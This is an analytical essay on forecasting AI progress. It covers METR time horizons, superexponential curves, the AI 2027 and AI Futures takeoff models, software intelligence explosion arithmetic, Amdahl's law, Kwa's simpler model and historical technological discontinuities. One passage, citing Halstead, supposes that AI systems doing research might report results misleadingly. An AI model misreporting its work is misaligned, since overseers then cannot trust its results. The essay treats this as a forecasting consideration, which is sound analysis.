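A small gain in ability can make an AI's time horizon infinite when the horizon is measured in human working time. Suppose an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer and then levels off at 79%. Its 80% horizon is finite. A slightly better AI that levels off at 81% has an infinite one, although the two would be almost equally useful. The jump from finite to infinite comes from converting ability into hours. The AI Futures Project accepts a version of this point, since it expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is not defined by human working time, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute while the time horizon grows superexponentially.

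The horizon a forecaster requires for the milestone also depends on how they interpret horizon lengths. When Kokotajlo tried an exponential curve in his own forecast, it changed how he interpreted horizon lengths in general, so he wasn't sure he should keep the same requirement for the Automated Coder.

### What the choice did to the dates

With median inputs, the original AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. Both dates include the speedup from AI helping with research.

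The shape of the curve mattered more in the December 2025 model. AI Futures Project reports that, with Kokotajlo's other inputs fixed, a pure exponential delayed the Automated Coder by about five years, to 2034. The newer model predicts much less help from AI before coding is automated, so the date probably depends more on the underlying trend. It also measures each doubling in effective compute instead of months. If each doubling takes 8% less than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first doubling takes.

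Kokotajlo's 2034 date assumed that the horizon would keep doubling at the rate in his main forecast. With a doubling time of about four months, which matched the recent trend, even the exponential curve gave 2030. If that faster pace lasted, most of the delay would disappear, so the shape of the curve matters most to someone who thinks the recent pace is temporary.

Kokotajlo leaned towards that view at the time. Other benchmarks had sped up as well, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, so the cause was probably something more general than easier doublings. He suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had expanded it rapidly since 2024 and could not keep up that rate once it used most of their training compute. He still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the speed-up was the start of a curve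 that reaches infinity.

### Telling the curves apart in advance

The exponential and superexponential curves are closest while METR can still measure models' time horizons. After a year, the original superexponential curve is only 21% above the exponential one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to its statistical method that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. An error like that changes the shape of the most recent part of the trend, where forecasters look for acceleration.

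METR does not trust 50% horizons above 16 hours on its current tasks, a limit that corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours. The original superexponential curve reaches four hours in the sixteenth month, when the exponential curve is at about 2.7 hours, so the two are only a factor of 1.5 apart. The 80% horizon of 3.1 hours used in the earlier example for May 2026 is close to the superexponential curve's 2.9 hours and well above the exponential curve's 2.2. But an exponential that doubles every 3.9 months instead of every 4.5 passes through 3.1 hours exactly.

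Longer tasks would help most, but they cost more, because METR has to build them and pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have nearly given up on measuring horizons by 2027. People might then be unable to tell steady growth from growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR already updates its chart irregularly and skips some models.

Researchers could also compare the time horizon with measures that don't depend on how long tasks take humans, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI research speeds up in general, the index should accelerate too. If the time horizon accelerates while the index rises at its old rate, a better explanation is that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Epoch AI and METR already collect the data for this comparison. However, a change in METR's tasks could produce the same pattern.

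If AI is approaching an infinite horizon, a single model's success rate should also fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer, and eventually stop falling. Researchers could see this flattening before the 80% horizon became infinite, but only if they had enough reliable long tasks.

Human results on the same tasks would make the test more informative. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate at each task length with people's, because people also fail more often at long tasks. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI will reach human-level horizons on that measure in roughly 2026 or 2027. It also says that METR's own measure does not yet give good support for a curve that becomes infinite. METR has put little weight on its human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. Kokotajlo wants a related measurement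 of how much AI's performance improves with more time and how far that improvement falls short of a person's. He said the result could change his forecast substantially in either direction.

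## How automated AI research produces a jump

A superexponential curve describes accelerating progress but doesn't explain it. Most forecasters who expect a jump expect automated research to cause it: AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If this loop is strong enough, AI could improve very quickly without any new chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that past returns to AI research suggest the loop could be that strong. But research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so the outcome depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

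### Research gets harder as it advances

Several forecasting models use the same law for the returns to research, which economists call a Jones model:

growth of *S* per year = *R* × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *S* is software efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of computation. *R* is research effort per year, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^β times as much research as the one before.

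If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last. A team that never grows and needs 6 months for the first doubling will need 8.5 months for the second, 12 for the third and 17 for the fourth. If AI tools make the same team permanently twice as fast, those doublings take 3, 4.2, 6 and 8.5 months. Each doubling takes half as long, but progress still slows down. To keep the doublings equally long, research effort would have to rise by 41% with each one, and to shorten them it would have to rise by more.

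A single speed-up in research can't start an explosion, however large it is. AI has to keep adding to the speed of research as it improves. The AI Futures Project missed this in its *AI 2027* timelines model, implicitly assuming that a lasting 2x speed-up in research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It corrected the assumption in its December 2025 model.

### The ratio of successive doubling times

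Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency brings *m* doublings of research speed. Research speed then doubles whenever efficiency has doubled 1/*m* times. Each such stage takes 2^(β/*m*) times as much research as the previous one, but the researchers are now working twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by the factor

*b* = 2^(β/*m*) ÷ 2

When *b* is below 1, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. This happens when *m* is larger than β, meaning that better software speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

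The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of research speed takes 6 months.

| *b* | *m* | Length of the first five doublings (months) | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 1 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | About 0.4 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 45 months | 13 years |

Five doublings make research 32 times as fast, and ten make it about 1,000 times as fast. In the first row, the second five doublings take less than three months in total, and the infinite series of doublings would end in month 20. The arithmetic is the same as for a time horizon whose doublings each take 30% less time than the last, but *b* describes the pace of research, not the difficulty of long tasks. No real process would reach infinity, and in the AI Futures Project's model, progress slows as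 AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

In the other two rows, research still gets much faster. A loop with *b* at or above 1 can produce a faster trend for several years, but only a loop with *b* below 1 produces runaway growth that could take AI far beyond human ability within months. A fairly small change in *m*, from 0.5 to 0.4, adds 15 months to the first five doublings and eight years to the first ten. Nobody has yet measured *m* well enough to tell those two values apart.

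### How *AI 2027* timed its takeoff

*AI 2027* used a simpler procedure for the period after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the path from there to superintelligence into three gaps. For each, they guessed how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more computing power, and how much the AI available at each end of the gap would speed up the work.

The first milestone in between is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the work of the best human researcher far faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.

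If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage with each unit of work completed, from *v*₁ to *v*₂, then

calendar time = human-only time × (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) ÷ ln(*v*₂/*v*₁)

| Gap | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months |
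| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 1.9 months |

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, automation shortens 118 years of human research to about ten months. Their full simulation gave a median of about a year. They also gave a 15% chance that the first gap doesn't exist, because the first superhuman coder might already be good enough at the rest of research.

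The human-only times include diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years of research effort to automate the company's median researcher and five more to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Those five years increase the total stock of research by half. The next gap is twice as large, so the stock has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If the earlier step had needed ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

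Dividing by large speed-ups makes the median look more precise than it is. For the last gap, the human-only estimate has an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years, and the simulated calendar time runs from about four days to more than a century. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch also estimated the first two gaps. Their medians were about six and a half months for the first and a year for the second, compared with three and a half months for each in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Only three or four people took part, but the difference shows how easily the takeoff in *AI 2027* becomes longer when other people supply the guesses.

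### Coding, research taste and full automation

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculates the speed-ups that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assigned by hand to their milestones. It divides research into two kinds of work. Coders build and run experiments, while researchers decide which experiments are worth running and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste.

AI Futures Project divides the model's output into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers, after which the company no longer needs human researchers. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when coding is fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third, AI improves itself without human help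 until it nears the limits of intelligence. The same formulas apply in all three stages, but different parts of them matter at different times.

Coding matters less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. A thousand times as many coders can prepare a thousand times as many experiments, but most of these would wait for a free chip. Adding coders in parallel is inefficient even when chips are available. Kokotajlo notes that in the model, multiplying the number of coders by 100 helps about as much as making each one ten times as fast.

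Better taste doesn't face this limit in the same way, because it makes each experiment more valuable. The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether taste alone could sustain an explosion after AI has taken over all research. It calls this case a taste-only singularity and applies the same test, *b* < 1, with *m* now measuring how quickly taste improves.

In the median case β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so *b* is 2^1.27 ÷ 2, or about 1.2. Each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone would not cause an explosion. *AI 2027* implied a *b* of about 0.7. But the inputs are so uncertain that doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

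Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The group based the new estimate on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. This is better than guessing a speed-up directly, but it assumes that taste behaves like skills that are easier to test. In the median case, taste would need to improve only 27% faster to bring *b* down to the boundary at 1.

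The full model can still produce a fast takeoff when *b* is above 1, because it also includes growing computing power and some continuing help from better coding. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI might also speed up chip design and production.

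Fast takeoffs are more common in simulations where coding is automated early. Among those that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower *b* than *AI 2027*. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and the group also assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo was not sure about this pattern, because if coding takes until the 2040s to automate, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power by then, and the first superhuman coder might improve extremely fast.

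### Davidson and Houlden's alternative

Tom Davidson had estimated in 2022 that, once AI does all AI research, each doubling of total research effort would double its productivity twice. That corresponds to a *b* of 2^(1/2) ÷ 2, or 0.71, almost the same as in *AI 2027*. He and Houlden later returned to the question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

The AI Futures Project says it starts from records of how much less computation AI needs over time to reach the same performance. It adjusts the result upward because better software also makes new abilities possible with the same amount of computation. It then expresses every gain as an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel.

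This has the advantage of starting from something people have measured for years. The AI Futures Project objects that counting parallel researchers is an unnatural way to describe a smarter researcher, and it expects research taste to drive most of any intelligence explosion. It also models computing power and research together, whereas Davidson and Houlden had to adjust their estimate separately for several of these factors.

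The objection seems right in principle. A hundred mediocre researchers may never think of the experiment that one excellent researcher would run first. But the AI Futures Project is replacing efficiency, a measured quantity that fits the question poorly, with taste, which fits it better but which hardly anyone has measured. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for the speed of takeoff than for the date when coding is automated. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about any particular input.

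### The time it takes to train a new model

The first version of the AI Futures Model applied every software improvement to the leading AI immediately. In practice, a company that discovers a better training method has to train a model with it before anyone benefits. The AI Futures Project added this step in August 2026 by simulating the leading AI's training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

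The delay matters most when the loop is strongest. Suppose a new model takes three months to train (an invented number) and no doubling can take less time than that. At a *b* of 0.7, the third doubling would otherwise take 2.9 months and later ones less, so each of them now takes three. The first five doublings then take 19 months instead of 17, but the first ten take 34 instead of 19. At a *b* of 1.2, the limit changes nothing because every doubling takes at least six months.

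A fixed minimum training time is too strict an assumption, because a company willing to accept smaller gains could train smaller models or update an existing one. Eth and Davidson also consider training time and the cost of experiments, and conclude that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Their claim that a workaround could exist is much weaker than a claim that companies will find one in time.

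The correction accounts for a delay that the group's forecasters hadn't thought of when they built the model, and they say the model may be missing others. Halstead allowed for these by giving each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of lasting at least six months, however fast the model made it.

### The work that AI can't yet do

A more general limit comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *f* of some work *s* times as fast, and the rest goes at the old speed, then

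total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

When *s* is very large, the work that hasn't been automated takes up nearly all the time, so the overall speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). Automating half the work can at most double the overall speed, and automating 90% can make it at most ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x figure for the superhuman coder already includes a limit of this kind. They assumed that coding would go about 100 times as fast, but that people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and plan the next ones. If the company kept its current way of working, coding would have to take up about 81% of research time for Amdahl's law to give a 5x speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reach 5x by assuming that the company reorganises.

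A team with a fifth of the company's chips would go only perhaps 1.5 times as fast today if it had all of them, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start a new experiment as soon as the last one finished and might go five times as fast, so it would be worth giving all the chips to the most valuable project. Other gains would come from running smaller experiments, catching bugs before they waste a run, stopping failed runs early and testing more variables at once. The forecast multiplies guesses for all of these gains and allows for the blind spots that identical copies of one AI would share. The result is 5.8x, which it lowers to 5x.

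The same approach gave 417x for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, but the forecasters rejected that figure because it seemed too high. That is also a reason to doubt the 5x, although the lower figure may be reasonable.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) centres on Amdahl's law. To keep the model understandable, its author, Thomas Kwa, used 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He assumed that AI automates a growing share of AI research but never all of it, and that people concentrate on the rest. If AI does 75% of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as much human labour.

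Research effort then depends on labour and computing power together:

*R* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and α and ζ determine how much each contributes. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. The table uses α = 0.2 and keeps *L* and *C* fixed.

| Share of research tasks automated | Gain in labour per remaining task | Gain in research output |
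|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.15x |
| 75% | 4x | 1.3x |
| 90% | 10x | 1.6x |
| 99% | 100x | 2.5x |

Even after AI has automated 99% of the tasks, research goes only two and a half times as fast if nobody adds chips. With the highest α in Kwa's range, it would go five times as fast.

Under his ranges, the loop cannot make software progress accelerate by itself. The number of researchers or chips must also keep growing. Doubling software efficiency raises the labour available per remaining task by at most 59%, and therefore research output by at most 18%, but the next doubling takes at least 23% more research because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

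In Kwa's model, computing power increases 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly after that. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its level at the start of 2026, and AI has automated 99% of AI research by about 2032. Kwa found that growth in computing power contributed more to this progress than growth in labour did, so his model produces it without a software intelligence explosion.

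Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His evidence is too weak for this claim. He describes his parameters as educated guesses and says the whole model took about 15 hours. He also can't test it on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The result does hold up under many changes to the inputs. To push the date past 2036, he needed both rapidly diminishing returns and slow automation.

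The model also leaves out research taste above the level needed for planning ordinary coding work. Kwa omitted it deliberately and warns that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. Extra AI labour mostly competes for the same chips unless the AI also has better taste, in which case it might find in ten experiments what a person would find in a thousand. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips therefore depends largely on how much better than the best human a researcher can be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the answer is at least 1,000 times better. They see no sign of returns falling off sharply among the best human researchers and no reason to think people are near the limit, which is consistent with a large multiple but doesn't establish that it is 1,000.

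### How far labour can replace computing power

Suppose a company suddenly has 100 times as much research labour but no more chips. Economists describe what happens next with a number ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

output = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights for labour and computing power, the possible gains are as follows.

| ρ | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
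|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | Unlimited |
| −0.15 | 6.8x | 102x |
| −0.5 | 3.3x | 4x |
| −2 | 1.4x | 1.4x |

If ρ is zero, the formula becomes a product of powers, and a company can always make up for missing chips with more labour. For any negative ρ, there is a limit to how much progress extra labour can produce without more chips. The AI Futures Project's median is −0.15, while Kwa uses zero. Lifland told Kwa that zero was implausible because it would also let a fixed number of researchers make unlimited progress if they had unlimited chips.

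Kwa was less troubled by that. He thinks people with unlimited computing power could build superintelligence in days or weeks, and that it could then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. He also replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models, so the choice of value barely affects his results. The figures in the table are consistent with this, since the gain from 100 times the labour falls only from 10x to 6.8x between zero and −0.15. The choice matters much more for a takeoff with millions of AI researchers, and a value as low as −0.5 would stop a labour-driven explosion almost immediately.

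There is little direct evidence of how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their estimate on how much research slows down when people have less computing power, because a researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 0.6 times their usual pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because work at leading AI companies needs more computation, and estimated that researchers with a thirtieth of the chips would work at 22% of their usual pace. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7x. Extending the unadjusted answer in the same way would give about 14x.

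Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied 7x by 3 for having many more researchers and by 2.5 for making each of them as good as the best. They roughly halved the result for lost diversity, which gave 26x. A second method started from about 5x, the average answer of five current or former AI company employees to a similar question, and arrived at 24x. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so well. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of their acquaintances, so an error in that factor would shift both results in the same direction.

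Lifland has another reply to the objection that chips are scarce. Researchers choose projects partly based on what is scarce, and skilled people are scarce now. A company with almost unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments, such as theory or studying how existing models work inside. This would help for a while, and current data would not show the benefit because no company has yet had a reason to switch. It is unknown how much of AI progress could come from such work.

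### Signs of the loop in 2026

AI's actual contribution to research limits the strength of the loop, and estimates of that contribution differed widely in 2026. Amdahl's law gives the share of tasks that AI would have to automate to produce each speed-up. METR's formula, again with α at 0.2 and a fixed supply of chips, then gives the effect on research output.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Share of tasks automated | Extra research output |
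|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of AI assistance | 1.04x to 1.2x | 4–17% | 1–4% |
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 (self-reported) | 1.25x | 20% | 5% |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7x | 41% | 11% |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 (self-reported) | 4x | 75% | 32% |

The AI Futures Project collects these figures to estimate when AI will automate coding. Greenblatt's figure covers all the labour in AI research, while the others mostly cover coding, so for them the last two columns probably exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. Even so, the most optimistic survey would mean that research was going about a third faster than it would have without AI, far less than the fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* attributes to its superhuman coder.

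Self-reports deserve particular caution here because people in a METR study cited by the AI Futures Project systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. METR's own figures in the first row are probably too low, so the true figure could easily lie between the first row and the last, a range wide enough to support almost any estimate of the loop's present strength.

Even if the trend in the surveys is accurate, a rapid rise in coding speed may not strengthen the loop much, because coding is the part of research where further speedups stop helping soonest. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate avoids this problem because it concerns the final result of research rather than coding speed. But it doesn't show that automated research caused the faster progress, which could also have come from more computing power or a new method that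 people discovered.

Evidence about research taste would be more useful for assessing a possible explosion, and a little of it appeared in 2026. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, according to the AI Futures Project. But the tests used tasks with checkable answers, and much of taste consists of judging ideas whose value nobody will know for months. An AI could do well on such tests and still judge those ideas poorly.

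The result still persuaded Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. If their other inputs were the same, Lifland's increase would lower *b* but leave it above 1, while Kokotajlo's value would probably take it below 1. So two people who built the model together can disagree about whether taste alone would produce an explosion.

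Halstead raises a different possibility, that AI's technical skill will improve faster than its reliability. If AI systems doing research report results misleadingly or reason badly about what an experiment shows, people will have to keep checking their work, and that checking will limit the pace of research. The uplift figures already reflect some of this lost time, since today's engineers also lose time to AI's mistakes. The trend would slow only if reliability improved more slowly than skill from now on.

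To get better data, Kwa suggests that researchers could repeat the same uplift study every few months, list which tasks companies automate each year, or give older models the work that people now hand to newer ones. The last option would take few resources and would show how much more research work AI can take over with each gain in capability. That is one of the two inputs that most affect the date in his model. The other is how quickly ideas get harder to find, which studies of AI assistance can't measure.

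## Jumps from thresholds, breakthroughs and measurement

AI could also make sudden jumps without speeding up its own research. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time. A researcher who tests single steps would measure a gain of less than one percentage point, even though customers would now find the AI reliable enough to be useful.

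### Thresholds on smooth curves

The invented AI in this table halves its error rate every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 100-step job | Longest job with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 4 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

Success on the 100-step job stays close to zero for two years and then rises by 48 points between years 3 and 5, although the AI improves at a constant rate. The last column doubles every year, so METR's time-horizon chart would show this AI's progress as a straight line.

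The calculation assumes that the AI never recovers from a mistake. If a single new release could notice and fix nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate on the long job would rise from 37% to 90%.

Transport records show a similar pattern. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first aeroplane of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have flown far enough. Aeroplanes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles.

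Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first to do so was bound to beat the existing record by a huge margin. Grace argues that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. To predict a jump in AI the same way, a forecaster has to know both the underlying trend and where the threshold is, but nobody knows how many steps an engineer's job contains or how many of the mistakes in it are fatal.

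### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about thresholds of this kind in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply.

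In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. By scoring image-recognition models more harshly, they also made those models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

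Their explanation covers many of the cases, but the jumps can still matter. A bank has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match may be the right score for a bank's arithmetic. Forecasters can still use the smoother score, which can improve before the exact-match score does, as an early warning.

Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. Even with smooth scoring, Du and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Other researchers found ways to predict the jumps. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (*Observational Scaling Laws*, 2024) used the general benchmark scores of weaker models to predict several supposedly emergent abilities in stronger ones. Snell and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent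 Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) gave small models extra training on a task and could then predict whether models with up to four times the compute could do it, which at recent growth rates gives at most a year's warning.

### How often past technologies jumped

The Atlantic records come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020. They wanted a base rate of jumps to apply to AI, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

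The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of those trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Ten events caused clear jumps of more than a century, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. Explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

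Thirty-two percent of the trends contained one of these large, clear jumps. This is closer to an upper limit than an average, because AI Impacts chose trends in which people already suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, made a rougher count of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show a jump this large and clear. Its author suspected that four was too many.

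Such counts give very different forecasts depending on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which would give a 1% chance per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, and at that rate an AI index that sets four records a year would have a 43% chance of at least one such jump in a decade. The two estimates differ so much because some of the historical trends contain centuries with hardly any data.

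Measuring jumps in years also works poorly for a fast-moving field like AI. If a quantity doubles every four months, a jump of ten years means a billionfold increase. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs or in ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, although AlexNet did much to start the present era of AI. The chess record was once four years ahead of its trend. A jump of that size is too small to count in the study, but it would bring a milestone forecast for 2031 forward to 2027.

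The size of a jump also depends on the curve people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. By Grace's account, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

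Grace's most useful finding for forecasters may be that sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress often coincide with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those, at least one coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic set a record for the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

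### Breakthroughs as a yearly chance

A forecaster can include unknown breakthroughs in a model by giving each year some chance of a new growth rate. Kokotajlo considered doing this for the time-horizon trend in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update.

Suppose a milestone needs ten more doublings at seven months each, or 70 months, and a breakthrough would permanently cut the doubling time to four months. If the breakthrough came in month 28, after four doublings, the other six would take 24 months and the milestone would arrive in month 52. The table shows the results for several yearly chances of a breakthrough.

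| Yearly chance of the breakthrough | Chance that it comes within 70 months | Median arrival of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | Month 70 |
| 10% | 46% | Month 70 |
| 20% | 73% | Month 56 |
| 30% | 88% | Month 50 |

A 10% yearly chance of a breakthrough leaves the median date unchanged, even though the milestone arrives early in nearly half of the possible futures. A forecaster who publishes only the median therefore doesn't show readers that a breakthrough is possible.

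The trend in AI capability has had perhaps one clear change of slope in about four years, which is very little evidence for choosing the yearly chance of such a change. If these changes come at random, that record is compatible with any yearly chance from about 1% to about 70%.

The model can also count the same progress twice. Past breakthroughs helped produce the trend, so forecasters who extend it in a straight line already assume that new ideas will keep coming at the usual rate. The extra chance should cover only larger than usual breakthroughs. Kokotajlo thought the two abilities current AI most plausibly lacked were learning continuously on the job and learning from less data. He wasn't sure that automating AI research required either, and he expected such breakthroughs to follow soon after research sped up. If so, their yearly chance would not be constant.

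### The change of slope in 2024

The possible change of slope appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The researchers fitted two joined straight lines to those records and tried 5,000 dates for the join. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the index rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The later rate is about 1.85 times the earlier one, hence the headline figure of a roughly 90% speedup. A gain of 30 points would take 3.6 years at the old rate and 1.9 at the new one.

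The speed-up is more certain than its size or date. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in 80–90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the 90% interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. The researchers did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the analysis doesn't show that anything changed abruptly.

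Many people attribute the faster trend to reasoning models, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the timing fits poorly. It dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024, and OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. Several non-reasoning models also lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI's estimate for METR's trend puts the change in October 2024, which fits the explanation much better. A few models can evidently move the estimated date by more than half a year.

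Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 and compared reasoning models with other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so they combined a one-off jump with a steeper slope, much like the superconductors of 1987. The pattern appeared in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. WeirdML had few early results, so a real change could have gone undetected. But the three measures on which progress sped up all emphasize mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

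### Unused computing power

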